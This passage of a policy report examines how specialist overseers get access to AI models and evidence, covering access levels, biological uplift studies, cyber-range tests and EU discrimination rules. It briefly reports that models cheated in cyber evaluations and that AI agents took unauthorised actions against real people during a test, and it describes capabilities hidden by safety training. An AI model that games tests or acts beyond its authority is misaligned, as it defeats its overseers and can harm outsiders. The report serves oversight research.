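# Direct versus intermediated access for specialist overseers of AI systems

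## Who are specialist overseers, and what counts as access?

A specialist overseer of AI is a public body or accredited evaluator whose mandate or expertise covers one kind of harm, such as biological weapons, cyberattack, discrimination or child sexual abuse. Companies hold most of the evidence it needs, including the AI models, the results of safety tests and the records of how a system has treated people. A specialist can seek this evidence directly from the company or through a central intermediary. The intermediary may be the general AI regulator, a government safety institute that tests new models or, in the European Union, a market surveillance authority (the national authority that enforces the EU's AI Act for systems on the market).

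Suppose an equality body receives complaints that a hiring tool ranks women below men with similar records, or a biosecurity agency hears that a new chatbot can guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus. It then has to decide whom to ask. The company that developed the model may know little about how an employer uses it, and the employer (the "deployer" in the AI Act) may know nothing about how the developer trained it. The regulator may know neither, but have the power to find out. If one of them agrees to help, the specialist may get documents, a login, or only a summary of tests that someone else ran.

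### Legal powers and contracts

In France, the Defender of Rights investigates complaints of discrimination and can demand documents and explanations. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the national cyber agency, can examine IT products on the market and ask their manufacturers for technical details. Australia's eSafety Commissioner can order online services to report what they do about child sexual abuse material. All three are public authorities with statutory powers. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, cannot give orders to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and works with the company by agreement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists SecureBio among the evaluators working with the company.

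Access that depends on a developer's consent comes with terms. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers who open non-public material to outside assessors typically do so through custom contracts that the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading developers, says its members use outside assessments where appropriate, to confirm their own safety claims or supplement their expertise. On that account, the developer decides when it needs a specialist, whereas a public authority with its own powers can decide for itself when to use one.

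Statutory power does not give an authority technical skill. A law can oblige a company to answer the authority's questions, but the authority may still have nobody who can design a test for a language model. The law may also apply to a local employer but not to a developer on another continent.

### Using a model and reading about it

Model access is the ability to run tests on a model. Document access is the ability to read safety reports, test results, logs, training records and internal correspondence. The two differ in more than content, and *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explains why.

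Shevlane observed that a trained model is both a file that people can copy and inspect and a tool that they can use. A developer can let people use the tool while keeping the file, an arrangement Shevlane called structured access. An early example was GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that approved users reached over the internet while the model stayed on servers outside their control. OpenAI could set rules for its use, watch for breaches and shut out offenders. Sharing selected information gives the developer no such control. It works for plain facts, such as how many warheads a country owns, but knowledge of how to build or run a technology serves good and bad uses alike. When Microsoft researchers worried about offensive output from their chatbot DialoGPT, they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could generate nothing until they found substitute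 code online, which gave them full use of the model.

A company can cancel an overseer's test account at any time, but it cannot take back a safety report once the overseer has read it. Document access therefore depends heavily on confidentiality rules, while model access depends on how the interface is designed and who can revoke it.

Shevlane's chapter is about the safe release of AI and treats oversight as a side issue, but later proposals took up several of its ideas. An outside researcher could send the developer an analysis tool, and the developer could run it on the model and return the results. Governments could require developers to give outside researchers a minimum level of access for studying a model's inner workings. A central hub could host models from many developers, with expert staff deciding who may use which capabilities. The hub would be a central intermediary, though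 Shevlane proposed it largely to help developers too small to build the infrastructure themselves.

### From black box to white box

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, turned the question round and asked what an outside auditor needs. They sorted access into kinds that most later work has kept:

- **Black-box access** lets the auditor put inputs into a system and study what comes out.
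- **Grey-box access** adds a limited view of the inside, for instance the probability the model gave to each word it might have produced.
- **White-box access** opens the whole system: its weights (the numbers that training has set), its activations (the values it computes on the way to an answer), its gradients (which show how small changes would alter the result) and the ability to fine-tune it, meaning to train it further on new examples.
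- **Outside-the-box access** covers the surrounding material, such as source code, training data, documentation, deployment details and the findings of the developer's own tests. It overlaps heavily with document access.

One argument against relying on black-box tests is that there are far too many possible inputs to try them all. Finding a harmful answer shows that the failure exists, but finding none shows little, because testers may not have asked the question that triggers it. Developers who know the test questions can also change the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

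Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its user's politics. With queries alone, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for pandering. With access to the internals, the auditor can test whether a classifier can predict from the model's internal state if the user is conservative or liberal. If it cannot, that is better evidence that the model will not pander on those grounds. An auditor could run the same test on a hiring model for an applicant's sex. Casper and colleagues concede that such methods are imperfect and still under study.

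Fine-tuning also lets an evaluator look for abilities that a model's safety training has hidden. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but this training can hide an ability without removing it, and further training on a few harmful examples can bring it back. A quicker way to look for hidden abilities is to test a helpful-only model, a version without the training to refuse harmful requests. A biosecurity specialist who tests only the public chatbot may learn a good deal about what it refuses to do without learning much about its biological capabilities.

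Some questions are about the training data and hardly involve the model. Casper and colleagues point to audits of widely used training datasets that found hateful, sexual and child-abuse-related content others had overlooked. The auditors could not have located those files by chatting with the finished model.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box access as the minimum an audit needs. It says queries yield concrete evidence about the system under audit and carry less risk than deeper access. This is compatible with the objections of Casper and colleagues to relying on black-box access alone, since a minimum can be necessary without being sufficient. Whether it is sufficient depends on what the overseer has to establish. Matched applications that get different scores are enough to show that a hiring tool treats some applicants differently. Showing that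 a model *cannot* help someone make a pathogen is much harder, so the objections apply in that case.

Developers' main objection to deeper access is that secrets will leak, which is a reasonable worry. An evaluator can work out parts of a model's architecture from the probabilities it returns, and a dishonest one could use a helpful-only model for a cyberattack. To reduce these risks, Casper and colleagues suggest an interface that lets auditors run white-box tests without copying the weights. Auditors can also develop a test on a mock model and submit it to run on the real one, or work in a secure room on the company's premises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear sites. Casper and colleagues think the larger obstacle, which these measures don't remove, is that developers have strong incentives to keep access shallow without a legal requirement.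 At the start of 2024, all publicly known outside audits of the leading proprietary models had been black-box.

### Three levels of access

By 2026 the vocabulary was precise enough for a graded scale. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) separate three things an evaluator needs (access to the model, information about it, and time) and combine them into three access levels. They wrote with the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in mind, which commits developers who sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not spell out what that means.

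| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries; versions from different points in training; helpful-only versions; the model's raw written reasoning; safety filters on or off | Adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, word probabilities, control over how the model picks words, and the filters' responses | Adds activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines, and full access to the filters |
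| Information | Standing instructions to the model; topics included in and excluded from training; the developer's assertions about its own tests; a description of safeguards and how well they perform | Adds detailed test methods and the settings for tools and model use | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, filter thresholds, and rules on staff access |
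| Testing time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes, or releases that hang on the test results |

The floor of 20 business days comes from the code, which treats it as appropriate for most evaluations. In practice, evaluators have had much less time. Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They argue that in three weeks or less, testers can run existing tests and find the obvious problems, but usually cannot design new methods or repeat a test that failed. But a longer window can delay a release, and the developer may keep changing the model, so that the version the evaluators tested differs from the one the public gets.

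The steps between access levels are less even than the labels suggest. Charnock and colleagues describe AL1 as offering minimal time and AL2 as offering longer windows, yet they set the same 20-day minimum for both. They also describe AL1 as offering minimal information, but it includes performance figures for safety filters, which their own taxonomy classes as substantial information. They class ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues classed it as white-box, and they count access to helpful-only models as black-box. A specialist offered "black-box access" should therefore ask whether that means the public chatbot or a special version trained not to refuse, with its filters switched off.

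Charnock and colleagues designed the three levels of access for tests of dangerous capabilities, and the levels fit biological and cyber risks fairly well. But an equality body usually wants to know how a system treated real applicants. The employer that deployed the system holds those records, and none of the three levels includes a deployer's logs.

Some evaluators have since obtained much more access than was normal in 2024. *METR's Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version shortly before release is too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company is still using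 the model internally. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began taking in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Much of this deeper access has gone to groups that study whether models deceive people or pursue goals of their own, and comparatively little to specialists in the four harms at issue here.

### Three routes to the evidence

Access routes differ in who stands between the specialist and the company, which is separate from how much the specialist may see. With direct access, the specialist asks the developer or deployer and receives the documents or uses the model without needing another body's consent. With intermediated access, another body decides on the request and obtains the material, runs the test, or passes on what it has. With brokered access, which lies between the two, a central body arranges and secures the access, but the specialist carries out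 the examination. Five questions distinguish these routes.

| | Direct | Brokered | Intermediated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may start a request? | The specialist, to the company | The specialist or the central body | The specialist, but only to the central body |
| Who approves it? | No third body; the law or the company's consent settles it | The central body, which agrees terms with the company | The central body, which may decline to pursue it |
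| Who runs the test? | The specialist | The specialist | The central body, or the company on its behalf |
| Who sees the raw results? | The specialist | The specialist, and often the central body | The central body, which chooses what to pass on |
| Who may publish? | The specialist, within the law or its contract | Whoever the terms allow | Usually the central body, or the specialist with its permission |

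Real arrangements will not always match a single column exactly, and the right to publish varies most. The approval row best distinguishes direct access from the other types, because it shows whether anyone besides the company can stop the specialist. The testing row distinguishes brokered from intermediated access.

Direct access can still be restricted. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week review, starting in early December 2026, in which the nonprofit research lab will examine OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. The access is direct because no regulator mediates it. But OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and it decides on any request for more access. It can ask for redactions, and the agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In return, Transluce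 keeps editorial control of its report and will disclose which requests OpenAI declined. An authority using statutory powers could also have direct access, with much less to negotiate.

A single specialist can have direct access to documents but only intermediated access to testing. In the hiring tool example, the equality body uses its own powers to obtain the tool's rankings and the applications behind them from the employer. The records show that women were ranked lower, but not why. The equality body now wants to submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, and for that it has to ask the market surveillance authority, which organises the test and reports back. The original 2024 text of Article 77 of the AI Act divided access in much this way, before the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act. If the authority declines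 to organise the test, the equality body keeps the records but cannot tell what caused the gap.

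## What do biosecurity and cyber specialists need to examine for themselves?

The equality body in the hiring example could describe its paired-application test in one sentence, and another authority could run it without knowing much about discrimination. Specialists in biological weapons and cyberattacks have a harder time describing theirs, and the law may forbid them from sharing some of what they know.

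An evaluation in either field has five steps. The evaluators first settle on a threat model, which describes who might cause harm with the AI and what stops them now. They then design tasks that stand in for the real harm, try to draw out everything the model can do (called elicitation), grade the results, and interpret what the grades mean outside the test. A generalist team can do some of these steps from written instructions, though which ones depends a good deal on the kind of test.

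### How evaluators test for biological risk

The cheapest method is an automated question set. Specialists write questions with known answers, and software puts them to the model and scores the replies. One such set, the Virology Capabilities Test, covers the practical problems that virologists face in the laboratory. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on it, even within the experts' own specialties. Once the questions exist, a generalist can run the test as well as a virologist can.

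In expert red-teaming, a specialist talks to the model at length and tries to get dangerous help out of it. An uplift study measures how much better people do at a task with AI than without it. The comparison group usually has internet access, because a determined novice would have it anyway.

Two uplift studies from February 2026 tested AI models from about mid-2025 and got very different results. Zhang and colleagues, a team mostly from Scale AI and SecureBio, gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects like English and philosophy alternated between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each, either with AI or without. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat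 experts on three of the four problem sets for which the researchers had expert scores. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices generally had ample time, so the comparison may favor the novices.

The other study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in a real laboratory. It recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, and randomly assigned 77 to work with AI and the internet and 76 to work with the internet alone. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

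The AI group did have a higher success rate at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing in a dish), 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Still, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

### Which steps need a biologist

The two studies are compatible, because one measured whether novices could answer hard questions and the other whether they could do the physical work. Which matters more depends on the threat model. The computer study is more relevant if the worry is a trained technician who lacks specialist knowledge, and the laboratory trial is more relevant if it is a complete beginner. Hong and colleagues also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it takes someone who knows how such projects fail to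 judge whether those would be the hardest parts. A specialist can write a threat model down and hand it over, but it will need revising as models improve, and the people running the tests may not notice when it does.

Task design also needs specialists, and even they misjudge it. Hong and colleagues planned their trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. A panel of subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Both forecasts were far too high, although cell culture turned out easier than expected. On the second day, so few people were passing the opening pipetting exercise that the researchers added an easier standard to let them move on. After the trial ended, but before they knew who was in which group, they lowered the threshold for producing the virus because the materials they had supplied made the original one unrealistic.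 A generalist team with a written protocol might have noticed that people were failing, but it would have been poorly placed to decide how far it could relax a standard before the task stopped measuring anything useful.

Generalists are at their strongest in elicitation. They know how to get a helpful-only model running, connect it to tools and give it enough computing time. The UK's AI Security Institute, or AISI, a government body that tests advanced models, has found that raising the usual caps on computing changes how capable a model appears. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model's raw written reasoning can help evaluators tell a refusal from a real limit. Zhang and colleagues' own scores show why that matters. When they tested models alone on one advanced virology task, they counted a refusal as zero, so the scores mix what the models could not do with what they would not do.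 (For human users, refusals were a smaller obstacle: 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.)

But an evaluator can have technical skill and still not know what to ask for. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored the novices using them, which suggests the novices were not getting all they could from the models. In the laboratory trial, people who used AI more heavily did no better at cell culture. Hong and colleagues suggest novices may not recognise a wrong or incomplete answer, or know what follow-up question to ask. A generalist evaluator who has never worked in a laboratory would have much the same trouble.

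A specialist's next question can depend on the model's last answer, so it can't always be written in advance. In one harmless example, a tester asks a model why a flask of cells keeps dying, and the model lists several causes. A biologist reading the list sees that it leaves out the one she would check first. She asks about that cause directly, and the model explains it correctly. She now knows that the model can supply this information, but not whether a beginner would ever get it, so she starts again and describes the symptoms as a beginner would. If the model had named the cause at once, she would have asked something else, perhaps how to tell it apart from a similar problem by eye.

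A safety institute could run the first conversation and send the biologist the transcript. She would spot the gap there too, but she would have to send each follow-up question through the institute and wait for the answer. A testing window of about a week leaves room for very few such rounds. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors who lack some kind of expertise bring in subcontractors or form consortia. The biologist could then ask the questions herself, even if someone else holds the contract with the developer.

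Some results need a specialist to grade them more than others do. In the laboratory trial, instruments took many of the measurements, such as counts of live cells, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. A biologist had to choose the thresholds, but a trained technician could apply them. Free-form advice is harder to grade. In a DNA assembly task, models often gave participants the wrong sequences and reagents, and a grader without the background to catch those errors could easily have given the advice full marks. The AI group requested its first materials sooner than the internet group but asked for the correct ones about as often.

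Short summaries do the most damage when specialists have to interpret a result. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. An institute could accurately report the finding without that limitation, and a biosecurity agency might take it to mean that AI did not help. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. An agency that saw these figures would know that a large effect is still possible. It would also want to know that the models date from mid-2025 and that Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

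### Secrets on the specialist's side

In nuclear weapons, the specialist overseer has secrets as well as the company. People discussing access usually assume that only the company has secrets and that the overseer wants them. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, knows which information would help someone build one, but it cannot share that knowledge with a company that lacks the necessary clearance.

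In August 2025, Anthropic described how it had worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) to detect worrying conversations about nuclear weapons development. The NNSA began assessing Anthropic's Claude models for proliferation risks in April 2024, and its staff red-teamed them for a year in a secure environment. The agency then listed indicators that separate worrying conversations from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email.

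In testing the classifier, the NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. So Anthropic generated artificial prompts from examples the agency provided. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic made changes in response, and the two repeated the cycle.

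In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. For all three figures to be right, nearly three quarters of the test prompts must have been harmful. If the test used about 300 prompts, only roughly 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless conversations would still flag none in a sample of 80 about one time in eleven.

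The classifier produced false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of real conversations. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing the coverage. A further step that reviews several flagged conversations together correctly classified these as harmless. The classifier also detected test prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running.

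The NNSA therefore gave Anthropic a list, some example prompts and a verdict on each label. Anthropic was able to build a working safeguard from these, and planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. But Anthropic cannot independently check whether the list omits a classified warning sign. A central AI regulator would not have solved this problem, because without cleared staff it could see no more than Anthropic could, and even with cleared staff it could not pass on anything the NNSA had to keep secret.

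Red-teaming can also give secrets away. If a weapons physicist keeps returning to one technical detail, anyone who reads the log can guess that the detail matters. Such a specialist needs to question the model where neither the developer nor an intermediary can read everything, which is hard to arrange when, as is usual, the developer hosts the model and monitors its use. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the partnership is also looking for ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments, which would bring the model to the people who hold the secrets.

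### A model against a hardened network

Cyber evaluators have an advantage over biologists because the attacks they want to test happen on computers. They can build a simulated network, called a cyber range, and see whether a model breaks into it.

The threat model can be fairly precise. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish against a well-defended target, given only a broad goal.

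AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published in December 2026, bears on the second condition. It describes a test in which three OpenAI models attacked Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far, which simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps over five months, and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber agency, reviewed the design. In its earlier ranges AISI planted a weak route for the model to find, but it did not plant one in Zero Energy.

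| Model | Runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. In April, the best result on an easier range had been three successes in ten attempts, by Claude Mythos Preview at AISI. That range involved a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network.

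The test conditions limit what can be concluded from this result. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the test shows what the models can do without them, but not what a member of the public could get them to do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the other limits. The range had automated security controls but nobody watching for intruders and responding. It had no cloud systems or real users, and the models had no internet access. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but they effectively started as an attacker with an existing foothold. In the next version, AISI plans to test getting into the network separately from moving around inside it. AISI regards the result as a lower bound on what the models can do.

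Of the five steps, task design took the most specialist work here. It also let AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, from 10 to 13 November, far less than the EU code's 20 business days. A specialist who knows in advance what to test can make up for a short window by preparing, but preparation won't help with a question that first comes up during the test.

Much of the elicitation is again a matter of money and engineering. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing or different prompts, and a generalist team could try all of those from instructions. Grading looks simpler than in biology because the model either reaches the target or doesn't, but someone has to check how it got there each time, since AISI reported in July 2026 that models cheated in all its evaluations of cyber ability. This check is harder in Zero Energy, which has no planted route for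 evaluators to compare against. It took people who understand attacks to see that the Astra models were forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

Test scores can be hard to interpret from difficulty labels alone. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular set the model challenges on real software and hardware. The model succeeded on 63% of the challenges labelled Easy, 30% of those labelled Medium, 39% of those labelled Hard and none of those labelled Elite. An official who saw only the labels would expect the model to do worse on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. To find out why it did better, someone would need to look at the challenges themselves.

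### What a cyber agency could learn from the report

A national cyber agency that had only AISI's published findings would learn that a model can break into a fairly well-defended network with no human help, and that a typical attempt costs less than $200. That is enough for a public warning. On the day AISI published, the NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), a blog post for organisations in general. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC told them to reassess their risk, expose less to the internet and apply security fixes within hours, advice it could give without running the model.

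As well as reading the results, the NCSC had reviewed the design of the range, so it could raise doubts about the test while AISI could still change it. Design review is a useful way for specialists to work through a central institute because they can contribute their knowledge before the test and see the results afterwards. But an agency can contribute only what it can share with the institute and its contractors, which is unlikely to include a list of real weaknesses in the country's power grid.

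The agency cannot learn from the published findings whether the model could get into that grid, because Zero Energy has different software, a different layout and nobody on duty. To find out, the agency would have to run the model against the grid's own systems, or a close copy of them, with people who know how those systems work. AISI did something similar on a smaller scale in July 2026, when its engineers used advanced models to look for faults in the institute's own cloud systems and found several settings that made them less secure than they should have been. The methods that took more human effort, including one in which a person worked alongside the model, gave clearer and more useful results. As with the biologist and the dying cells, the person decides what to try next based on what the model has just found.

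The results of such a test are, in effect, directions for breaking in. An agency may not want them on a developer's servers or in an AI regulator's files, so it may need to run the model inside its own secure systems. But an agency that needs a model may not have access to it, even when other parts of its government do. In spring 2026, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's AI testing institute had Claude Mythos Preview, while CISA, the agency that helps defend American civilian networks, did not.

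The strongest reason to involve a central institute in these tests is that they can go wrong. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AISI found that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations, and it has since tightened the security of its testing. A cyber agency new to running such models would benefit from that experience before testing one on anything connected to a live power station. The agency can still examine the model itself while the institute helps with containment.

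### What another body can relay

The table covers evidence that a central intermediary might pass on to a specialist, and knowledge that the specialist might pass on to the intermediary or developer.

| Material | Can another body relay it? | What the specialist needs with it, or loses |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on an automated question set | Yes | The model version, the safeguards in place, the computing allowed and how the scorers treated refusals |
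| Results of an uplift trial or cyber range | Yes | The full conditions and ranges of uncertainty; a one-line finding can mislead |
| A threat model or test design | Mostly | A chance to revise it as models improve and early results come in |
| Transcripts of another team's tests | In part | The specialist can regrade the answers but cannot ask the next question |
| Expert red-teaming | No | Each question depends on the last answer, so the specialist has to use the model |
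| General warnings to the public or industry | Yes | A sound report is enough |
| Tests of a country's own systems | No | The model, the systems and the people who know them, in a place where the findings stay secret |
| Classified knowledge of weapons | Only in reduced form | Indicators, example prompts and verdicts can pass; the reasons behind them may not |

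## What do discrimination and child-safety specialists need to examine?

Biosecurity and cyber specialists mostly want to know what a model could help someone do, while an equality body mostly needs a deployer's records of how a system has already affected people. A child-safety specialist may want to know whether a model can produce images of child sexual abuse, but in many countries it may be a crime to test this by trying to generate them.

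### Who holds the evidence of discrimination

The AI Act distinguishes a system's provider from its deployer. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines the provider as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. A hiring tool can involve three companies. One trains a general-purpose language model, and another builds the tool on top of it, with instructions for turning an application into a score. The third, the employer, chooses what information to feed in, what score is needed for an interview and whether a recruiter may overrule the tool.

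Any of these choices can create or close a gap between men and women. Two employers could buy the same tool and end up treating women quite differently because one interviews the top half of its applicants and the other the top tenth. If an equality body gave the underlying model identical CVs under male and female names and got different scores, it would have good reason to examine every tool built on that model, but it still wouldn't know how many women a particular employer had wrongly rejected. And a model that passed the test could still power a tool that marks down career breaks, which would probably hurt more mothers than fathers.

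### A tool that is right 90% of the time

Suppose 800 men and 200 women apply to one employer, and half of each group are suitable for the job. The tool shortlists some and rejects the rest.

| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Suitable applicants | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Suitable, but rejected | 16 (4% of suitable men) | 18 (18% of suitable women) | 34 (6.8%) |
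| Unsuitable, but shortlisted | 64 (16% of unsuitable men) | 2 (2% of unsuitable women) | 66 (13.2%) |
| Correct decisions | 720 (90%) | 180 (90%) | 900 (90%) |

The vendor could truthfully advertise 90% accuracy. The tool is also right about 90% of the men and 90% of the women, so an employer that checked its accuracy separately for each sex would find nothing wrong. But most of its mistakes about men help them, while most of its mistakes about women hurt them. A suitable woman is four and a half times as likely as a suitable man to be turned away.

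An equality body could find part of the problem from two columns of data, each applicant's sex and the tool's decision. These would show that 56% of the men and 42% of the women reached the shortlist. The employer could reply that a smaller share of the women were suitable. To check this, the body needs to know whether each applicant was suitable, including those the employer rejected and so never saw at work. Someone has to reassess those applications without seeing the tool's score or, as far as possible, the applicant's sex.

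A small sample would not be enough to rule out chance. If the body examined one application in ten, it would have about ten suitable women and forty suitable men, and could expect to find roughly two wrongful rejections in each group. To trace the cause, it would also need the scores, the cut-off, the information the tool read, the version and settings in use at the time, and a log of cases where recruiters overruled the tool.

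Even if the company that trained the language model handed over its weights, the equality body would have none of this. Logs would help, and the AI Act requires them for high-risk systems, which include most hiring tools. But EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital-rights groups, points out that the EU has postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for many systems. Tools already on the market by then may be exempt unless someone substantially modifies them.

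### What outsiders found in Rotterdam's welfare model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to score welfare recipients on the risk that they were breaking the rules, and investigated those with high scores. Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, obtained the model and its training data after a long series of freedom-of-information requests, and published its analysis with the magazine WIRED in March 2023. The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, sex, command of Dutch and caseworkers' impressions.

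The reporters could run the model themselves, so they could change one characteristic at a time and see how the score changed. They found that being a woman, being a parent or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's score.

Working from documents, Rotterdam's court of audit warned in 2021 that the model's inputs could produce biased results, and the city stopped using the model that year. But a list of inputs doesn't show how much each one affects a person's score. Rotterdam's model combined 500 decision trees, and in such a model the same fact can raise one person's score and lower another's. To measure the effect on a single mother with poor Dutch, someone has to run the model on her details.

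The training data covered 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated, so it could show who had come under suspicion in the past, but not how many rule-breakers the city had missed among people it seldom checked. Similarly, an employer doesn't know how the applicants it rejected would have performed.

Amsterdam later tried to build a fairer model, which Lighthouse Reports investigated with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw in 2025. An early version wrongly flagged people who were not Dutch nationals more often than those who were, and the city adjusted the training data until that gap shrank. In a 2023 pilot on real applications, the model was instead biased against Dutch nationals and women, and the city dropped the project. An equality body that had read only the test results from before the pilot would probably have been reassured.

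A discrimination specialist therefore needs the deployer's records first. To explain why the decisions came out as they did, the specialist also needs to examine the model. In Rotterdam, the relevant model was the city's own scoring system.

### Sensitive data and Article 4a

Comparing error rates between groups requires knowing who belongs to which group. An employer often knows its applicants' sex but is much less likely to know their ethnicity, religion, disability or sexual orientation, because EU data-protection law treats these as special categories of data that organisations may process only under an exception.

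Article 4a, which the Digital Omnibus on AI added to the AI Act in July 2026, allows exceptional use of this data to detect and correct bias. The original Act gave that permission only to providers of high-risk systems. The new article extends it to the deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models.

The organisation may process the data only if doing so is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. It must limit re-use, secure the data, control who sees it and record why it was needed. It may not share the data with other parties, and it must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

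An employer doesn't need Article 4a to run paired applications from invented people, because their ethnicity is invented too. But it has to know which real applicants belonged to a minority to calculate how often it wrongly rejected them.

The ban on sharing could cause difficulty for an overseer because Article 4a does not say whether a public authority counts as one of the "other parties". An equality body, even one with information rights under Article 77, may have to argue that its own powers prevail. Deletion is also a problem, since an employer could find a bias against disabled applicants, fix it, delete the data as the law requires, and then receive a complaint from someone it rejected before the fix. The employer could reduce this problem by keeping the totals for each group, as in the hiring table, provided that nobody could identify an individual from them.

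The extended permission also does not require anyone to look for bias. An employer that never collects its applicants' ethnicity has no such data to give the equality body, whatever powers that body has.

EDRi and its partners have the opposite objection to Article 4a. They argue that it makes sensitive data a normal part of AI development, and that pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes) is weak protection when AI tools can re-identify people. They also argue that regulators will find it harder to notice misuse in systems outside the high-risk class, because those systems escape most of the Act's requirements. It is hard to address both their concern and the equality body's, because a rule that keeps sensitive data from third parties also keeps it from most people who could check the employer's calculations.

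### Why testing for abuse imagery can be a crime

The obvious way to find out whether a model will produce an illegal image is to ask it for one. But if the model complies, the tester possesses the image and may have committed an offence by making it.

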